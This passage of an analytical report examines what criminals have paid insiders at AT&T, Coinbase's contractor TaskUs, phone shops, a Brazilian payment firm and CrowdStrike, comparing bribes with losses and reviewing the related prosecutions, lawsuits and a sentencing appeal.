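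In a similar fraud, the access continued after the insider had left the company. In 2025 Richard Sherman, a former employee of another telecommunications company, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of Telecommunications Company Admits to Wire Fraud Conspiracy* explains that he managed the account of a customer that was allowed to have phones unlocked. Around 2013, before he left, he created false accounts that seemed to belong to an affiliate of that customer. He and others used them to unlock phones in bulk until August 2020. The scheme didn't require anyone to run a program at work, and the carrier thought it was serving a legitimate client.

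Outsiders can steal an employee's login instead of paying for it. The IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022) describes a man who unlocked T-Mobile phones with stolen staff credentials. The judge ordered him to repay about $28.5 million.

### What the employees received

Fahd paid three AT&T workers $922,000, according to the Associated Press, or more exactly $921,700, according to Top Class Actions (2021). The indictment and The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* put the bribes at more than $1 million. The figures may well be compatible, since the higher one is not limited to three people, and both work out to roughly 50 cents a phone.

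The largest known sum paid to one person is $428,500 over five years, or about $86,000 a year. Prosecutors gave this figure in their 2019 announcement, before they had proved the charges, and it does not appear in the indictment. If that person was one of the three workers, the other two received about $493,000 between them.

These sums are much larger than those AT&T first knew about. In 2015 the company alleged that Sapatin had received $10,500 by the time it discovered the malware, and that another employee had made at least $20,000. Both figures cover payments only up to 2013, but they still suggest that a victim's first estimate of a bribe may be less than the full amount.

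Prosecutors found from limited records that Fahd had made at least $5.3 million. The payments to the three workers totalled about a sixth of that. At $10 to $50 an unlock, customers would have paid at least $19 million for 1.9 million phones. Either the companies that took the orders kept most of the money, or Fahd earned much more than prosecutors could trace.

### Arrest and sentences

Prosecutors charged Fahd and Jiwani in 2017. Four of the 14 counts in the 2018 indictment relied on the Travel Act and Washington State's law against commercial bribery. Hong Kong police arrested Fahd on 4 February 2018 at the United States' request. Jiwani had died by the time Hong Kong extradited Fahd in August 2019.

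Fahd pleaded guilty in September 2020. Prosecutors asked for 15 years in prison, and in September 2021 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 12. The judge noted that Fahd had continued the scheme even after he knew the authorities were investigating him. In a letter to the court, Fahd wrote that he had become "obsessed with the money" and had destroyed the lives of those around him. He did not help the government recover any of the money.

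The employees received far lighter sentences than Fahd. Sapatin, his main contact at AT&T, got 18 months in prison, and two workers with smaller roles got probation. Courts had also ordered bribed employees to repay about $877,000, nearly as much as the three workers had received. Fahd's restitution order was therefore set at AT&T's total loss minus that $877,000.

### How AT&T calculated its loss

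AT&T put its loss at $201,497,430.94, which is what customers still owed on their phones when they stopped paying. The figure excludes the service contracts they abandoned, so Threatpost was wrong to describe it as lost subscription fees.

The loss averages about $106 for each of the 1.9 million phones, well below the price of a new top-end model. Many owners must have paid off most of what they owed, or kept paying after the unlock. If those who stopped paying had owed $400 each, for example, they would have been only about a quarter of all owners.

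The figure could overstate what the bribes cost AT&T. Some of these customers would have stopped paying even if their phones had stayed locked, and any debt that AT&T later collected should be subtracted, since an unlock didn't cancel what a customer owed. The figure could also understate the cost, because the missing service revenue could be large and AT&T had to pay for its investigation. The court accepted the company's figure as the basis for restitution, and it is a reasonable estimate of unpaid phone bills.

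The harm to the public is less clear, because much of what AT&T lost went to customers who got a phone without paying the full price. Prosecutors argued that shareholders and other customers would eventually bear the cost, but nobody suffered harm as serious as Saudi dissidents faced. AT&T told VICE in 2015 that the scheme had not involved improper access to customer information or harmed its customers.

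That was partly because Fahd chose to sell phone unlocks. He had malware inside a major phone company and the logins of its staff, and Threatpost pointed out that such access could also have been used for ransomware or large-scale espionage. The $201 million covers only the unlocked phones, so it is a poor measure of what the same employees' help could have been worth to a buyer with other aims.

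## Buying customer records from Coinbase's outsourced support agents

The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents needed them only to open customers' records and photograph the screen, whereas Fahd needed AT&T's employees to change something in the company's systems. Coinbase has confirmed the bribes and says more than 69,000 customers were affected. Customers suing TaskUs, which employed at least some of the agents, allege that the criminals paid $200 a photograph. TaskUs denies the allegations.

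### From a support screen to a phone call

Coinbase hired TaskUs to answer customers' questions from a service centre in Indore. Agents need to see a customer's account to explain a missing transfer, so Coinbase gave TaskUs access to customer records. According to Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a stolen record could include the customer's name, address, phone number, account balance, past transactions and an image of a passport or driving licence. Coinbase masked the bank account number and all but the last four digits of the Social Security number.

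The agents did not get passwords or private keys, the secret codes that let their holder move cryptocurrency, so the records alone were not enough to empty an account. But a fraudster could use the balances to choose whom to call, then pose convincingly as a Coinbase employee by reciting a recent transfer and the last four digits of the customer's Social Security number. Masking the other digits did little to prevent this kind of fraud.

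Federal prosecutors in New York have described how such calls work in the case of Christian Nieves, 21, whose arrest became public in early December 2026. According to InternetUA's *У США заарештували шахрая, який викрав понад $6 млн у клієнтів Coinbase* (2026), he and others allegedly sent Coinbase customers emails, texts and automated calls warning of suspicious activity, then posed as support staff and urged them to act quickly. They allegedly told some customers to move their cryptocurrency to a "safe" wallet the group controlled, and sent others to fake Coinbase websites that collected login details and seed phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a wallet.

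Waqas (2026), in *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*, puts the alleged thefts at more than $6 million from over 50 customers. Prosecutors charged Nieves over the calls, not the bribes, and he may have had no connection with the agents in Indore. The alleged thefts average about $120,000 a victim, enough to buy 600 photographs at $200 each before the callers took their share, which helps to explain why a fraudster might pay that price.

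In May 2025 someone claiming to have the same records tried to extort $20 million from Coinbase itself. In *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), Coinbase refused to pay and instead offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the arrest and conviction of those responsible. Even if it had paid, Coinbase could not have checked that the criminals had deleted every copy.

### What the customers allege about TaskUs

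The customers' lawyers filed their most detailed account in September 2025, based partly on information from a former TaskUs employee. They allege that one agent in Indore began stealing records in September 2024, and that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues until January 2025. Fahd's first contacts at AT&T had found new insiders for him in much the same way.

Weiss reports that the plaintiffs also accuse team leaders and operations managers of taking part. If so, the scheme included the people best placed to notice an agent pointing a phone at a screen.

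The plaintiffs call the arrangement a "hub-and-spoke conspiracy", meaning that separate groups of employees dealt with the same central people. They claim that this protected the scheme "even if one of the spokes in the conspiracy was caught", as quoted in a news report republished by MEXC, another cryptocurrency exchange. The buyers appear to have belonged to "the Comm", a loose collective of criminal hackers in their teens and twenties, according to Weiss's earlier reporting.

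The buyers allegedly paid for each photograph, whereas Fahd's group allegedly offered regular payments. Paying per photograph lets a buyer withhold the money until the photograph arrives, but it also rewards the agent for taking as many as possible, which makes the theft easier to notice. On some days the agent in Indore allegedly took 200, or one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift. When TaskUs discovered the thefts, her phone allegedly held data on more than 10,000 customers.

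In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase’s Customer Service Provider Sued Over Data Breach* (2025), TaskUs said that a "much broader, coordinated criminal campaign" had recruited the two employees it caught and had also affected other companies serving the same client. TaskUs later alleged that some of Coinbase's own employees were involved, but gave no details.

Coinbase's statements lend some support to the claim about other providers. In June 2025 the company said it had cut ties with "the TaskUs personnel involved and other overseas agents", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*.

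### Checking the plaintiffs' figures

The plaintiffs estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000, according to another report that MEXC republished. That would pay for 2,500 photographs at $200 each. But the agent in Indore allegedly had data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone alone. At that price, one photograph for each of them would have cost the buyers more than $2 million, and the data of all 69,000 customers would have cost almost $14 million.

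These figures could still be compatible. The $500,000 is a minimum, so the lawyers may have counted only the payments they had evidence for. The buyers may also have paid for only some of the photographs, perhaps those of customers with large balances. The plaintiffs allege that the data was on the agent's phone, which doesn't prove that she sold all of it.

One photograph might also have shown several customers. If each showed four, she would have needed 2,500 photographs to cover 10,000 people, and they would have cost exactly $500,000, leaving nothing for the colleagues she allegedly recruited. But a single customer's record could include identity documents and a list of transactions, so it might just as easily have taken several photographs, which would widen the gap.

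The daily figure is physically possible. At 200 photographs a day, the agent would have needed 50 working days to reach 10,000, and there were nearly 100 between the start of September and the middle of January. It is harder to believe that she was paid for all of them, because she would have earned $40,000 a day and the buyers would have spent the whole $500,000 on her within 13 working days.

If $500,000 had covered all 69,000 customers, the average would have been about $7 each. Most likely the total was well above $500,000, or the buyers did not pay for many of the photographs, or both. The $200 may have been what they paid for a picture they wanted, in which case the average per stolen record would be lower.

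TaskUs's account also leaves part of the theft unexplained. If its two employees had each photographed 200 customers' records every working day from the start of September to mid-January, they would have reached about 40,000 customers, well short of 69,000. Unless they had a faster method, other people must have taken the rest. Those people could have been colleagues in Indore, as the plaintiffs allege, or staff at other providers, as TaskUs suggests.

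### Why buyers approached a contractor's staff

Coinbase's overseas agents earned less than $5,000 a year, according to Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the technology industry, so $200 for a photograph was about two weeks' pay. The contractor's agents could open records as useful to a fraudster as anything a better-paid employee in San Francisco could see. A buyer who wanted only those records had little reason to approach the more expensive employee.

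Outsourcing also divides responsibility for monitoring staff between companies. Coinbase says its own monitoring detected agents improperly opening customer information, but TaskUs ran the service centre and supervised its staff. An investigator would want to know whether a customer had asked for help and whether the agent had a phone out at the desk, and different companies probably held those two facts.

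TaskUs had faced similar accusations before anyone approached the agents in Indore. Blockworks' *Coinbase data breach victims mull legal strategy* describes a 2022 lawsuit against TaskUs and the e-commerce company Shopify over a data breach at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The customers who sued claimed that TaskUs employees had stolen their data. The case ended in 2025 with a settlement for an undisclosed sum, but the settlement doesn't establish that the theft happened as they claimed.

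After the breach, Coinbase announced a new support centre in the United States and tighter monitoring at all its locations. In a quarterly securities filing, Coinbase (2026) also reported moving some support jobs from contractors to its own employees. This change gives Coinbase more control over hiring and supervision, and higher pay may make a small bribe less tempting. But it does not remove the risk, since the insiders at Twitter and AT&T were employees of those companies. Limiting which records an agent can open would help wherever the agent works.

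### Four months without a warning

Coinbase dated the breach to 26 December 2024. Security researchers disputed this, and White quotes one who described "ongoing access via multiple insiders over a prolonged period of time". The plaintiffs say the thefts began in September 2024, more than three months earlier.

In January 2025, TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore, according to Weiss, although the original lawsuit put the number at 300. The plaintiffs say the conspiracy had spread so far that TaskUs couldn't identify everyone in it. A company might also dismiss a whole team to reassure a client, so neither figure is a count of bribed agents.

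The plaintiffs also allege that on 10 February TaskUs fired the human resources staff who had been investigating the breach, which they call concealment. They point out that, less than a week before Coinbase disclosed the breach publicly, TaskUs's founders and the investment firm Blackstone reached a deal to take TaskUs private at a valuation of $1.62 billion. TaskUs says it reported the thefts to Coinbase immediately.

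Coinbase announced the breach on 15 May. It told regulators it had learned of the breach that month, when the ransom demand arrived. But White notes that the company later admitted it had known in January that support agents were opening customer data suspiciously. According to its letter to customers, it had also sacked the agents before the demand arrived. Coinbase may have thought at first that it was dealing with a few dishonest agents, and realised only in May that outsiders had collected tens of thousands of records.

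Even so, an earlier warning could have helped customers. The fraud works because people assume that only Coinbase would know their balance and recent transfers. Customers who knew that criminals might have this information would have had a reason to hang up. In February ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, wrote that Coinbase users were losing "tens of millions every month" to scams. Bribed agents may not have supplied the data for all of these scams, but a warning about callers who knew account details would have been useful wherever the data came from. Coinbase said in its letter that law enforcement had not delayed the notice.

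### What the breach cost

In May 2025 Coinbase expected to spend $180 million to $400 million on reimbursing customers and dealing with the breach. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in related expenses for that quarter. According to the company's 2026 filing, its losses consisted of voluntary reimbursements and direct legal costs, minus any money it recovered. In the first half of 2026 it recovered about $25 million more than it spent on the incident. That would reduce the cost to about $281 million, not counting the second half of 2025.

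This is a better guide to the harm than the May estimate, but Coinbase decided which claims to accept. It promised to repay eligible retail customers who had sent money to the fraudsters "as a direct result of this incident". Some customers had probably been deceived by callers who got their details elsewhere, and it can be hard to distinguish them from victims of this incident.

One customer, Teixeira, alleges in a South Dakota lawsuit that criminals used his exposed information to steal about $400,000 in cryptocurrency, and that Coinbase failed to help when he reported it. The records also created a danger that repayment cannot remove, because they could show where a person lived and how much cryptocurrency they owned. Some users reportedly hired bodyguards because they feared kidnapping.

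### Arrests and lawsuits

In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that a former customer service agent had been arrested in India, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported that the agent in Indore was arrested in January 2025. That is probably a mistake, because the same article wrongly calls the customers' lawyers "prosecutors", and TaskUs mentioned only dismissing the people involved.

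US prosecutors have pursued people accused of impersonating Coinbase. In June 2025, well before Nieves's arrest, ZachXBT linked his online alias to at least $4 million in thefts. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office has charged another man, Ronald Spektor, and Coinbase says it helped identify him and the customers he allegedly defrauded. A conviction for impersonation calls would not by itself show who paid the support agents.

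The customers' lawsuits have moved slowly. In August 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) combined cases from around the country in New York. TaskUs had opposed including the case against it. In September, a judge said the firm would be a "major participant" in the combined litigation, according to *Coinbase Vendor Called 'Major' Cog In 'Insider Bribery' MDL* (Brush, 2025).

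Coinbase's user agreement contains an arbitration clause, which can send a customer's claim to a private hearing instead of a court. The lawyers who made the $200 allegation had sued only TaskUs because they feared that adding Coinbase would lead to a long fight over arbitration. Another group of lawyers wanted to pursue both companies together. In February 2026 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) added Teixeira's case to those before Judge Edgardo Ramos in New York. Coinbase had not yet filed its motion for arbitration.

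That dispute also affects what the public will learn about the bribes, because evidence may never come out if the claims go to private hearings or settle early. Bank transfers, cryptocurrency payments or messages between the agents and their buyers could show how many photographs the buyers paid $200 for and how many they paid nothing for.

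## How criminals advertise for insiders and pay them

Fahd found his first AT&T contact on Facebook, and the agent in Indore allegedly recruited people she already worked with. Other buyers advertise to strangers on criminal forums or the messaging app Telegram, naming a company or a type of job and describing what they want done. Some employees also post unsolicited offers of access to their employer's systems.

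Intel 471, whose research Pogorelec summarises, analysed 85 records of this trade for a study published in 2026. Of these, 45 concerned recruitment. In another 15, people claimed they could get something done inside a company, and 12 advertised services that relied on an insider's help. The rest included offers of data, a guide to recruiting insiders and one complaint.

### Who the buyers want

Transport companies appeared most often in Intel 471's sample, in 19 leads, ahead of technology companies with 17 and telecommunications companies with 15. This ranking is approximate, because a lead could mention several industries and the researchers could not tie another 26 leads to a specific industry.

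One false entry in a courier's tracking system can be worth the price of the parcel's supposed contents, which helps explain why transport comes first. According to TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, which draws on two years of watching the same kind of forums and channels, online marketplaces treat the courier's scan as proof of what happened. If an insider marks a parcel as delivered, the marketplace releases the payment, even to a seller who sent nothing. If the insider marks it "Return to sender", the marketplace reverses a genuine sale.

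TrendAI concludes that the most valuable insiders can approve a transaction, restore an account or override a fraud check, which an outsider could not do convincingly. At social media companies, buyers want staff who will reinstate banned accounts or approve fraudulent advertisements. At petrol stations, they want someone who can be alone with the payment terminal long enough to fit a card skimmer. Phone company staff are among the best paid, because a single employee can get around the login codes that protect a customer's email and bank accounts.

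The firm saw few listings involving government employees and suggests that recruiters may handle those privately. It also expects demand for staff at AI companies to grow as those companies accumulate model weights and training data. This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't include an estimate of what such insiders would charge.

### What the advertisements can tell us

Nobody knows how big this market is. The security firm NordStellar found 25 posts seeking insiders in twelve months, according to BetaNews' *Cybercriminals recruit malicious insiders via the dark web*. Flashpoint's *Insider Threats* (2026) reports 91,321 "instances" of insider activity in 2025. The two firms presumably searched different places, and Flashpoint also counted posts by insiders offering themselves, but the gap is so wide that neither number is much use as a measure of the trade.

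Flashpoint's later figures are much lower. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats* reports about 34 posts a day between July 2025 and July 2026, but also 12,653 posts in July 2026 alone. These figures conflict. The 12,653 is probably the total for the year, since 34 or 35 posts a day would add up to about that many.

Flashpoint found that insiders selling their own access wrote 75% of the posts it counted, whereas most of Intel 471's records were of buyers recruiting insiders. Willing employees have to undercut one another if they outnumber buyers, but a good insider can hold out for more if buyers are the larger group. The published counts don't show which group is larger.

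All these firms sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to make the threat look large. Even a careful count would only cover advertisements. The advertiser may be a police officer or a fraudster with no access to sell, and some advertisements may never get a reply. Intel 471's 85 records are therefore good evidence of what criminals ask for and how they propose to pay, but poor evidence of how many deals go through or at what price.

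Advertised sums also call for caution, because an advertiser can promise a large payment to attract replies and then bargain it down or pay nothing. Hackread's *Insiders Offered Cash by Cybercriminals to Bypass Company Security* describes research by the security firm Check Point that found offers of up to $15,000 for access inside companies such as Apple and Coinbase.

### Ways of paying

In the simplest arrangement, the insider receives a fixed sum for each action, such as moving a phone number or resetting an account, whether or not the buyer then steals anything. In a one-off sale, the insider hands over a login or a batch of data and then has no say in how the buyer uses it. Intel 471 also found continuing arrangements, like the $2,000 every two weeks that Fahd's group allegedly offered at AT&T.

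Some buyers offer a share of the proceeds. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse Review of December 2025* describes a failed attempt by the ransomware gang Medusa to recruit a BBC employee, in which the gang offered 15% of a future ransom and then 25%. The buyer pays nothing unless the crime succeeds, but the insider takes the risk at the start, gets paid last, and has to trust the thieves' account of how much they made.

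Buyers also pay referral fees to people who introduce suitable employees, and a broker may arrange the whole deal. According to Pogorelec, the money may go directly to the insider, to a facilitator, or to several people based on their roles. The insider may therefore receive less than the advertised price.

### Trusting a stranger

Neither side can sue if the other cheats. The buyer may take the login and not pay, or come back later with threats. The supposed employee may never have worked at the company. Either of them may be talking to the police, and meeting in person does not remove that risk. Roger Willis, the seismic analyst in *Perrin*, had met his recruiters and still let the FBI record them.

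Escrow reduces the risk of not getting paid. The buyer deposits the money with a third person both sides accept, often someone with a long record on the forum. Once the insider does the job and the buyer confirms that it worked, the third person releases the money, usually after taking a fee. The third person also settles any dispute. TrendAI also found "guarantor services" in this market. Without escrow, the two sides can split the payment into stages to limit what either could lose at any point, and a buyer can ask for proof of access before paying anything.

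Escrow works best when both sides can quickly see whether the insider has delivered, as with a SIM swap. A promise to keep malware running for six months is much harder to judge, and the escrow holder would have to keep the money all that time. Escrow also doesn't protect against informers, since an undercover officer can deposit money as easily as a criminal can.

A broker helps more with that second problem. Someone who has already arranged several deals knows which insiders delivered and which buyers paid, and would lose business by introducing a police officer. The broker can also keep the two sides from learning each other's names. But the broker can identify both sides after an arrest, so using one replaces many small risks with a larger one.

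### What a SIM swap costs

The best evidence of what criminals actually pay insiders comes from US prosecutions of phone company store workers who took money for SIM swaps.

Stephen Defiore, a phone company sales representative in Florida, pleaded guilty in 2021 for his role in a SIM swap scam. For each swap, a co-conspirator sent him the customer's phone number, a four-digit PIN and the number of the new SIM card, and Defiore entered the change, according to *Former Phone Company Employee Pleads Guilty for Role in Sim Swap Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Louisiana, 2021). He typically received about $500 a day, and he collected about $2,325 in twelve payments over three weeks in October and November 2018. The scam targeted at least 19 people, so if he carried out the swaps for all of them, he earned at most about $122 for each.

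Kenneth Carter, who worked at an AT&T store in Portland, Oregon, was paid much more for the same work at about the same time. Daily Tidings' *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (2026) reports that he and others received $1,000 to $2,000 a swap between May 2018 and November 2019, though Carter may have had to share that money. The buyer's preparation doesn't obviously explain the difference, because Carter also had victims' personal details, including at least one Social Security number. Defiore may not have known what other people were charging.

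Carter's case also shows how easily the size of a theft gets exaggerated. According to the headline, his swaps drained nearly $600,000 from customers. But an FBI item on Newsroom America describes that sum, $593,963 for three victims, as the *intended* loss, meaning what the thieves tried to take. The one completed withdrawal that Daily Tidings describes was $99,528, sent to a bank account in Portugal, and the judge ordered Carter to repay that amount. He was sentenced to 16 months in prison in September 2026. He also admitted swapping other customers' numbers, so neither sum covers everything he made possible.

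In 2021, a buyer agreed to pay Jonathan Katz, a store manager in New Jersey, $1,000 in bitcoin for each customer whose SIM he swapped, plus a percentage, according to Commsrisk's *SIM Swapping Telco Manager Paid 1000 Plus a Percentage per Each Fraud*. A percentage gives the insider a reason to pick rich victims, or at least to keep doing swaps. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced Katz's guilty plea in *Former Telecommunications Company Manager Admits Role in SIM Swapping Scheme* (2024). Investigators had traced the bitcoin payments to his own cryptocurrency account.

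Some store workers have allegedly sold customer information rather than SIM swaps. FOX 5 Atlanta's *FOX 11 tracks down Verizon employee accused of taking bribes* describes a federal complaint accusing Fendley Joseph, then a Verizon store worker in California, of taking $3,500 for customers' personal details. Prosecutors linked the details to a $100,000 theft.

### What one swap can steal

The largest single theft in these cases began at a shop in Connecticut. The victim, cryptocurrency investor Michael Terpin, had already lost money in 2017, when hackers impersonated him and got AT&T to move his number to another SIM card. AT&T then gave him a six-digit security code instead of the usual four-digit one and put a prominent warning on his file.

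In 2018 Ellis Pinsky got round the code by bribing Jahmil Smith, who worked for an AT&T-authorised retailer. According to the undisputed facts in *Terpin v. AT&T Mobility* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), Smith was alone in the shop during normal hours. He bypassed the identity check by hand, typed a false note that he had verified the customer, and moved Terpin's number to a phone that Pinsky and his associates controlled.

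Pinsky requested password resets, which now came to that phone, and used them to get into Terpin's online accounts. He found a text file with the passwords to Terpin's digital wallets in the trash folder of Terpin's Microsoft file storage. Terpin values the stolen cryptocurrency at $24 million. The court did not state how much Smith received.

AT&T argued that the theft had depended on a long run of luck. Terpin had not protected his Gmail account with two-factor authentication, he had pasted his wallet passwords into an unprotected file, and Microsoft's software had kept a copy online after he deleted it. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether these facts cleared AT&T of liability. But AT&T's list is a convincing account of what a buyer gets for a bribe. A SIM swap delivers a phone number, and the buyer has to pay before knowing whether it will lead to anything worth stealing.

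This uncertainty probably helps keep the price of a swap low. Individual victims of "The Community", a group that bribed phone company staff, lost anywhere from under $2,000 to over $5 million, according to The Record's *Member of group connected to multimillion-dollar cryptocurrency theft sentenced*. The smallest of those thefts would barely have covered a bribe at Carter's rates.

Buyers could also avoid paying a bribe by ringing customer service and pretending to be the victim, as the same group sometimes did and Terpin's first attackers had done. A bribe is worth paying when that trick fails, for instance because the customer has a stronger code. Even then, a buyer could usually approach another employee. According to Commsrisk, Pinsky searched the internet for phone company employees, wrote to them, and estimated that about one in ten agreed. Thousands of shop workers could make the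 same change, so no single one could charge much.

The judge also ruled that AT&T was not responsible for Smith's conduct, because a worker who takes a bribe to defeat the company's checks acts only in his own interest. Terpin could still pursue a claim against the company for failing to protect his account.

### A Brazilian IT worker's password

C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian banks to PIX, the central bank's instant payment system. In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested João Nazareno Roque, a 48-year-old member of the company's IT team, after thieves used his login to steal about $100 million. The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft* reports that he told police he had sold the login. The details below come from police and Brazilian news reports, and no court had tested them at the time.

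Roque was recruited in person rather than through an advertisement. According to Bitdefender, a stranger who already knew a good deal about his job approached him outside a bar in March 2025 and offered cash for his login. A motorcycle courier brought 5,000 reais, about $900, and Roque handed over his username and password.

Two weeks later he opened an account on Notion, an online note-taking service, where the buyers left him instructions. For another 10,000 reais, also delivered by courier, he entered commands into C&M's system from his own computer, according to TechNadu's *Tragic Fall*. Security Affairs' *IT Worker arrested for selling access in $100M PIX cyber heist* reports that he helped build a tool for diverting money, which may be the same work. The two payments totaled 15,000 reais, or about $2,700.

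The buyers doubled their offer for the second job, but Roque was now in a weaker position because, having sold his password, he could not easily report them. Paying in stages protects a buyer against an insider who disappears. It can also draw in someone who might have refused if the stranger outside the bar had described the whole job at the outset.

In one night, the thieves sent fraudulent PIX transfers from at least six financial institutions connected through C&M. TechNadu puts the total at about 540 million reais ($100 million), and CyberInsider at roughly 800 million ($140 million). Bitdefender reports that investigators quickly froze about half the money. There was no evidence that the thieves had broken into the central bank or the accounts of the banks' customers.

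Roque had only recently moved into a junior programming role, according to CyberInsider. At a company that links banks to a national payment system, even a junior employee's login can give access to a great deal of money, and the buyers seem to have understood this better than he did. There is no sign in the reports that he bargained over a share.

### The CrowdStrike screenshots

In October 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike dismissed an employee who had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. The company confirmed this the following month, after a hacking group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters published screenshots on Telegram. The screenshots showed internal dashboards and a link to the staff login page, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*.

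The hackers first presented the pictures as proof that they had broken into CrowdStrike through Gainsight, whose software connects to its customers' sales records. Information Age's *CrowdStrike fires insider for working with hackers* reports that CrowdStrike called this false and said nobody had compromised its systems.

Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* quotes a claim by the group ShinyHunters that it "agreed to pay the insider $25,000" for access to CrowdStrike's network. This is weak evidence of a price, because the hackers had an interest in sounding successful and their story about Gainsight had just been discredited. The quote also doesn't show that they paid. The $25,000 was for network access, which CrowdStrike says they never got, so it shouldn't be treated as the price of the screenshots or compared with the $200 a picture alleged at Coinbase.

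A cautious buyer might ask for screenshots as proof before paying for access. If that happened here, CrowdStrike caught its employee after the employee shared the screenshots but before the sale. For a few days, the screenshots still helped the hackers claim a break-in at a well-known security company.

### Quick deals and slow recruitment

Defiore was a paid insider for about three weeks, but Binasaker took almost six months to go from touring Twitter's office to giving a watch. He had reason to go slowly, because he wanted someone who would look at the same critics' accounts repeatedly. An angry employee who went to the newspapers could also have embarrassed a government. A thief using an alias loses little when a store worker refuses, and can write to another the same afternoon.

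The prices criminals pay insiders are easier to discover because the deals are made quickly. The buyer and the insider have no relationship to protect, so they state the job and the payment, and investigators can later match the two. In the Saudi case, by contrast, the jury had to infer the bargain. This difference is one reason most known prices come from criminals buying small, repeatable favours.

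The division is not strict, however. Intel 471 found that some criminal recruiters also use deception or build a relationship over time, and whoever sent the stranger to the bar in São Paulo had done some research first. A government could also use the quick market by hiring a broker or posting under an alias. An employee who sold a login that way would have no way to know who bought it.

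## How cheap insiders have been, and what the known prices leave out

Stephen Defiore moved phone customers' numbers to new SIM cards for roughly $120 a time. Ahmad Abouammo looked up two Saudi critics' accounts at Twitter and gained $242,000. Side by side, the payments in the main cases look like this:

| Insider | Status of the figures | Total paid | Per record or action | Compared with pay | Loss-to-bribe ratio |
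|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouammo, Twitter | Trial evidence | $242,000 | About $121,000 an account | About 16 months' pay | No established loss |
| Three AT&T call-centre workers | Reported after Fahd's guilty plea | $922,000 (average $307,000 each) | About 50 cents a phone | Salaries not public | About 200 to 1 |
| Coinbase's outsourced agents | Allegations in a civil suit | At least $500,000 | $200 a picture | About two weeks' pay a picture | At most 800 to 1 |
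| Roque, C&M Software | Police account | About $2,700 | About $900 for a password | Salary not public | About 36,000 to 1 |
| Defiore, phone company | Guilty plea | $2,325 | About $120 a SIM swap | Salary not public | Loss not public |
| Carter, AT&T shop | Conviction | Not public | $1,000 to $2,000 a SIM swap | Salary not public | 50 or 100 to 1 on one theft |
| Joseph, Verizon shop | Criminal complaint | $3,500 | Not public | Salary not public | About 29 to 1 |

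The loss-to-bribe ratio is the victim's loss divided by what the insiders received. AT&T lost $201.5 million, which is 219 times the $922,000 in bribes. The bribes averaged 49 cents for each of the 1,900,033 phones. If the bribes were more than $1 million, as also published, the ratio falls to about 200. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the loss and the number of phones when the judge sentenced Fahd, but it gave no total for the bribes, so the ratio combines numbers from different sources.

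The Coinbase ratio is much less certain. The figure of 800 to 1 comes from dividing the highest cost estimate, the $400 million that Weiss reports, by the plaintiffs' minimum of $500,000 in bribes. Coinbase's later accounts point to a cost of about $281 million, which lowers the ratio to about 560 to 1. At that cost, the ratio drops to about 140 to 1 if the bribes totaled $2 million, the price of one photograph for each customer on the Indore agent's phone.

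The agents in Indore may not have been cheap relative to their wages, although Fortune (2025) links their low pay to their willingness to take bribes. According to MEXC, the complaint equates $500,000 with the yearly pay of more than 100 employees in India. At that rate, the $200 paid for one photograph was about two weeks' pay, which is generous. An American shop worker on $40,000 a year earns about $1,500 in two weeks, which is in the middle of the range for Carter's SIM swaps.

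### What the ratio measures

The $5.3 million that prosecutors traced to Fahd is a better guide to what he could have afforded to pay the AT&T workers than the ratio of 200 to 1. He never had $201 million to share, because much of it stayed with customers who stopped paying for their phones. Even so, some of the workers probably could have charged far more.

So the ratio is only a rough measure of how good a deal the buyer got, and an even rougher one of the insider's price. João Roque allegedly sold his password for 5,000 reais before the theft. He would have received the same money if the thieves had failed that night, which would have made the ratio zero, or if the banks had noticed more slowly, which might have doubled it. The size of the loss depended on what the buyers did with his login and how quickly others stopped them, and he had little control over either.

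A company can still use the ratio to decide how much to spend on prevention, because it compares the damage with what an attacker had to pay. But the company can't use it to work out what the insider would have demanded.

### The appeal court's ruling on Twitter's loss

US sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for fraud as the victim's loss rises, but nobody had measured what Twitter lost. In 2022 Judge Chen tried to estimate the loss from the $242,000 that Abouammo had gained through bribery. He reasoned that the price a buyer will pay can show what something is worth, and that Saudi Arabia had in effect paid that much for Twitter's confidential data.

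A loss of between $150,000 and $250,000 raised the offence level by ten levels under the sentencing guidelines. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the recommended range was 70 to 87 months, well above the 42 months Judge Chen imposed.

In December 2024 the appeal court rejected this calculation in the U.S. Department of Justice's case against Abouammo, partly on legal grounds. The guideline itself mentioned only "loss", while the official commentary allowed judges to substitute the defendant's gain. The court had ruled in 2023 that judges must defer to the commentary only where the guideline is genuinely ambiguous. The judges said "loss" could not mean a gain that was not even presented as an estimate of what the victim had lost.

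Prosecutors answered that the bribe approximated the loss because it was the market value of Twitter's exclusive control over its data. The judges found "too much of a disconnect" between the bribe and the loss, and no evidence connecting them. They threw out the sentences but let the government try again to prove a loss.

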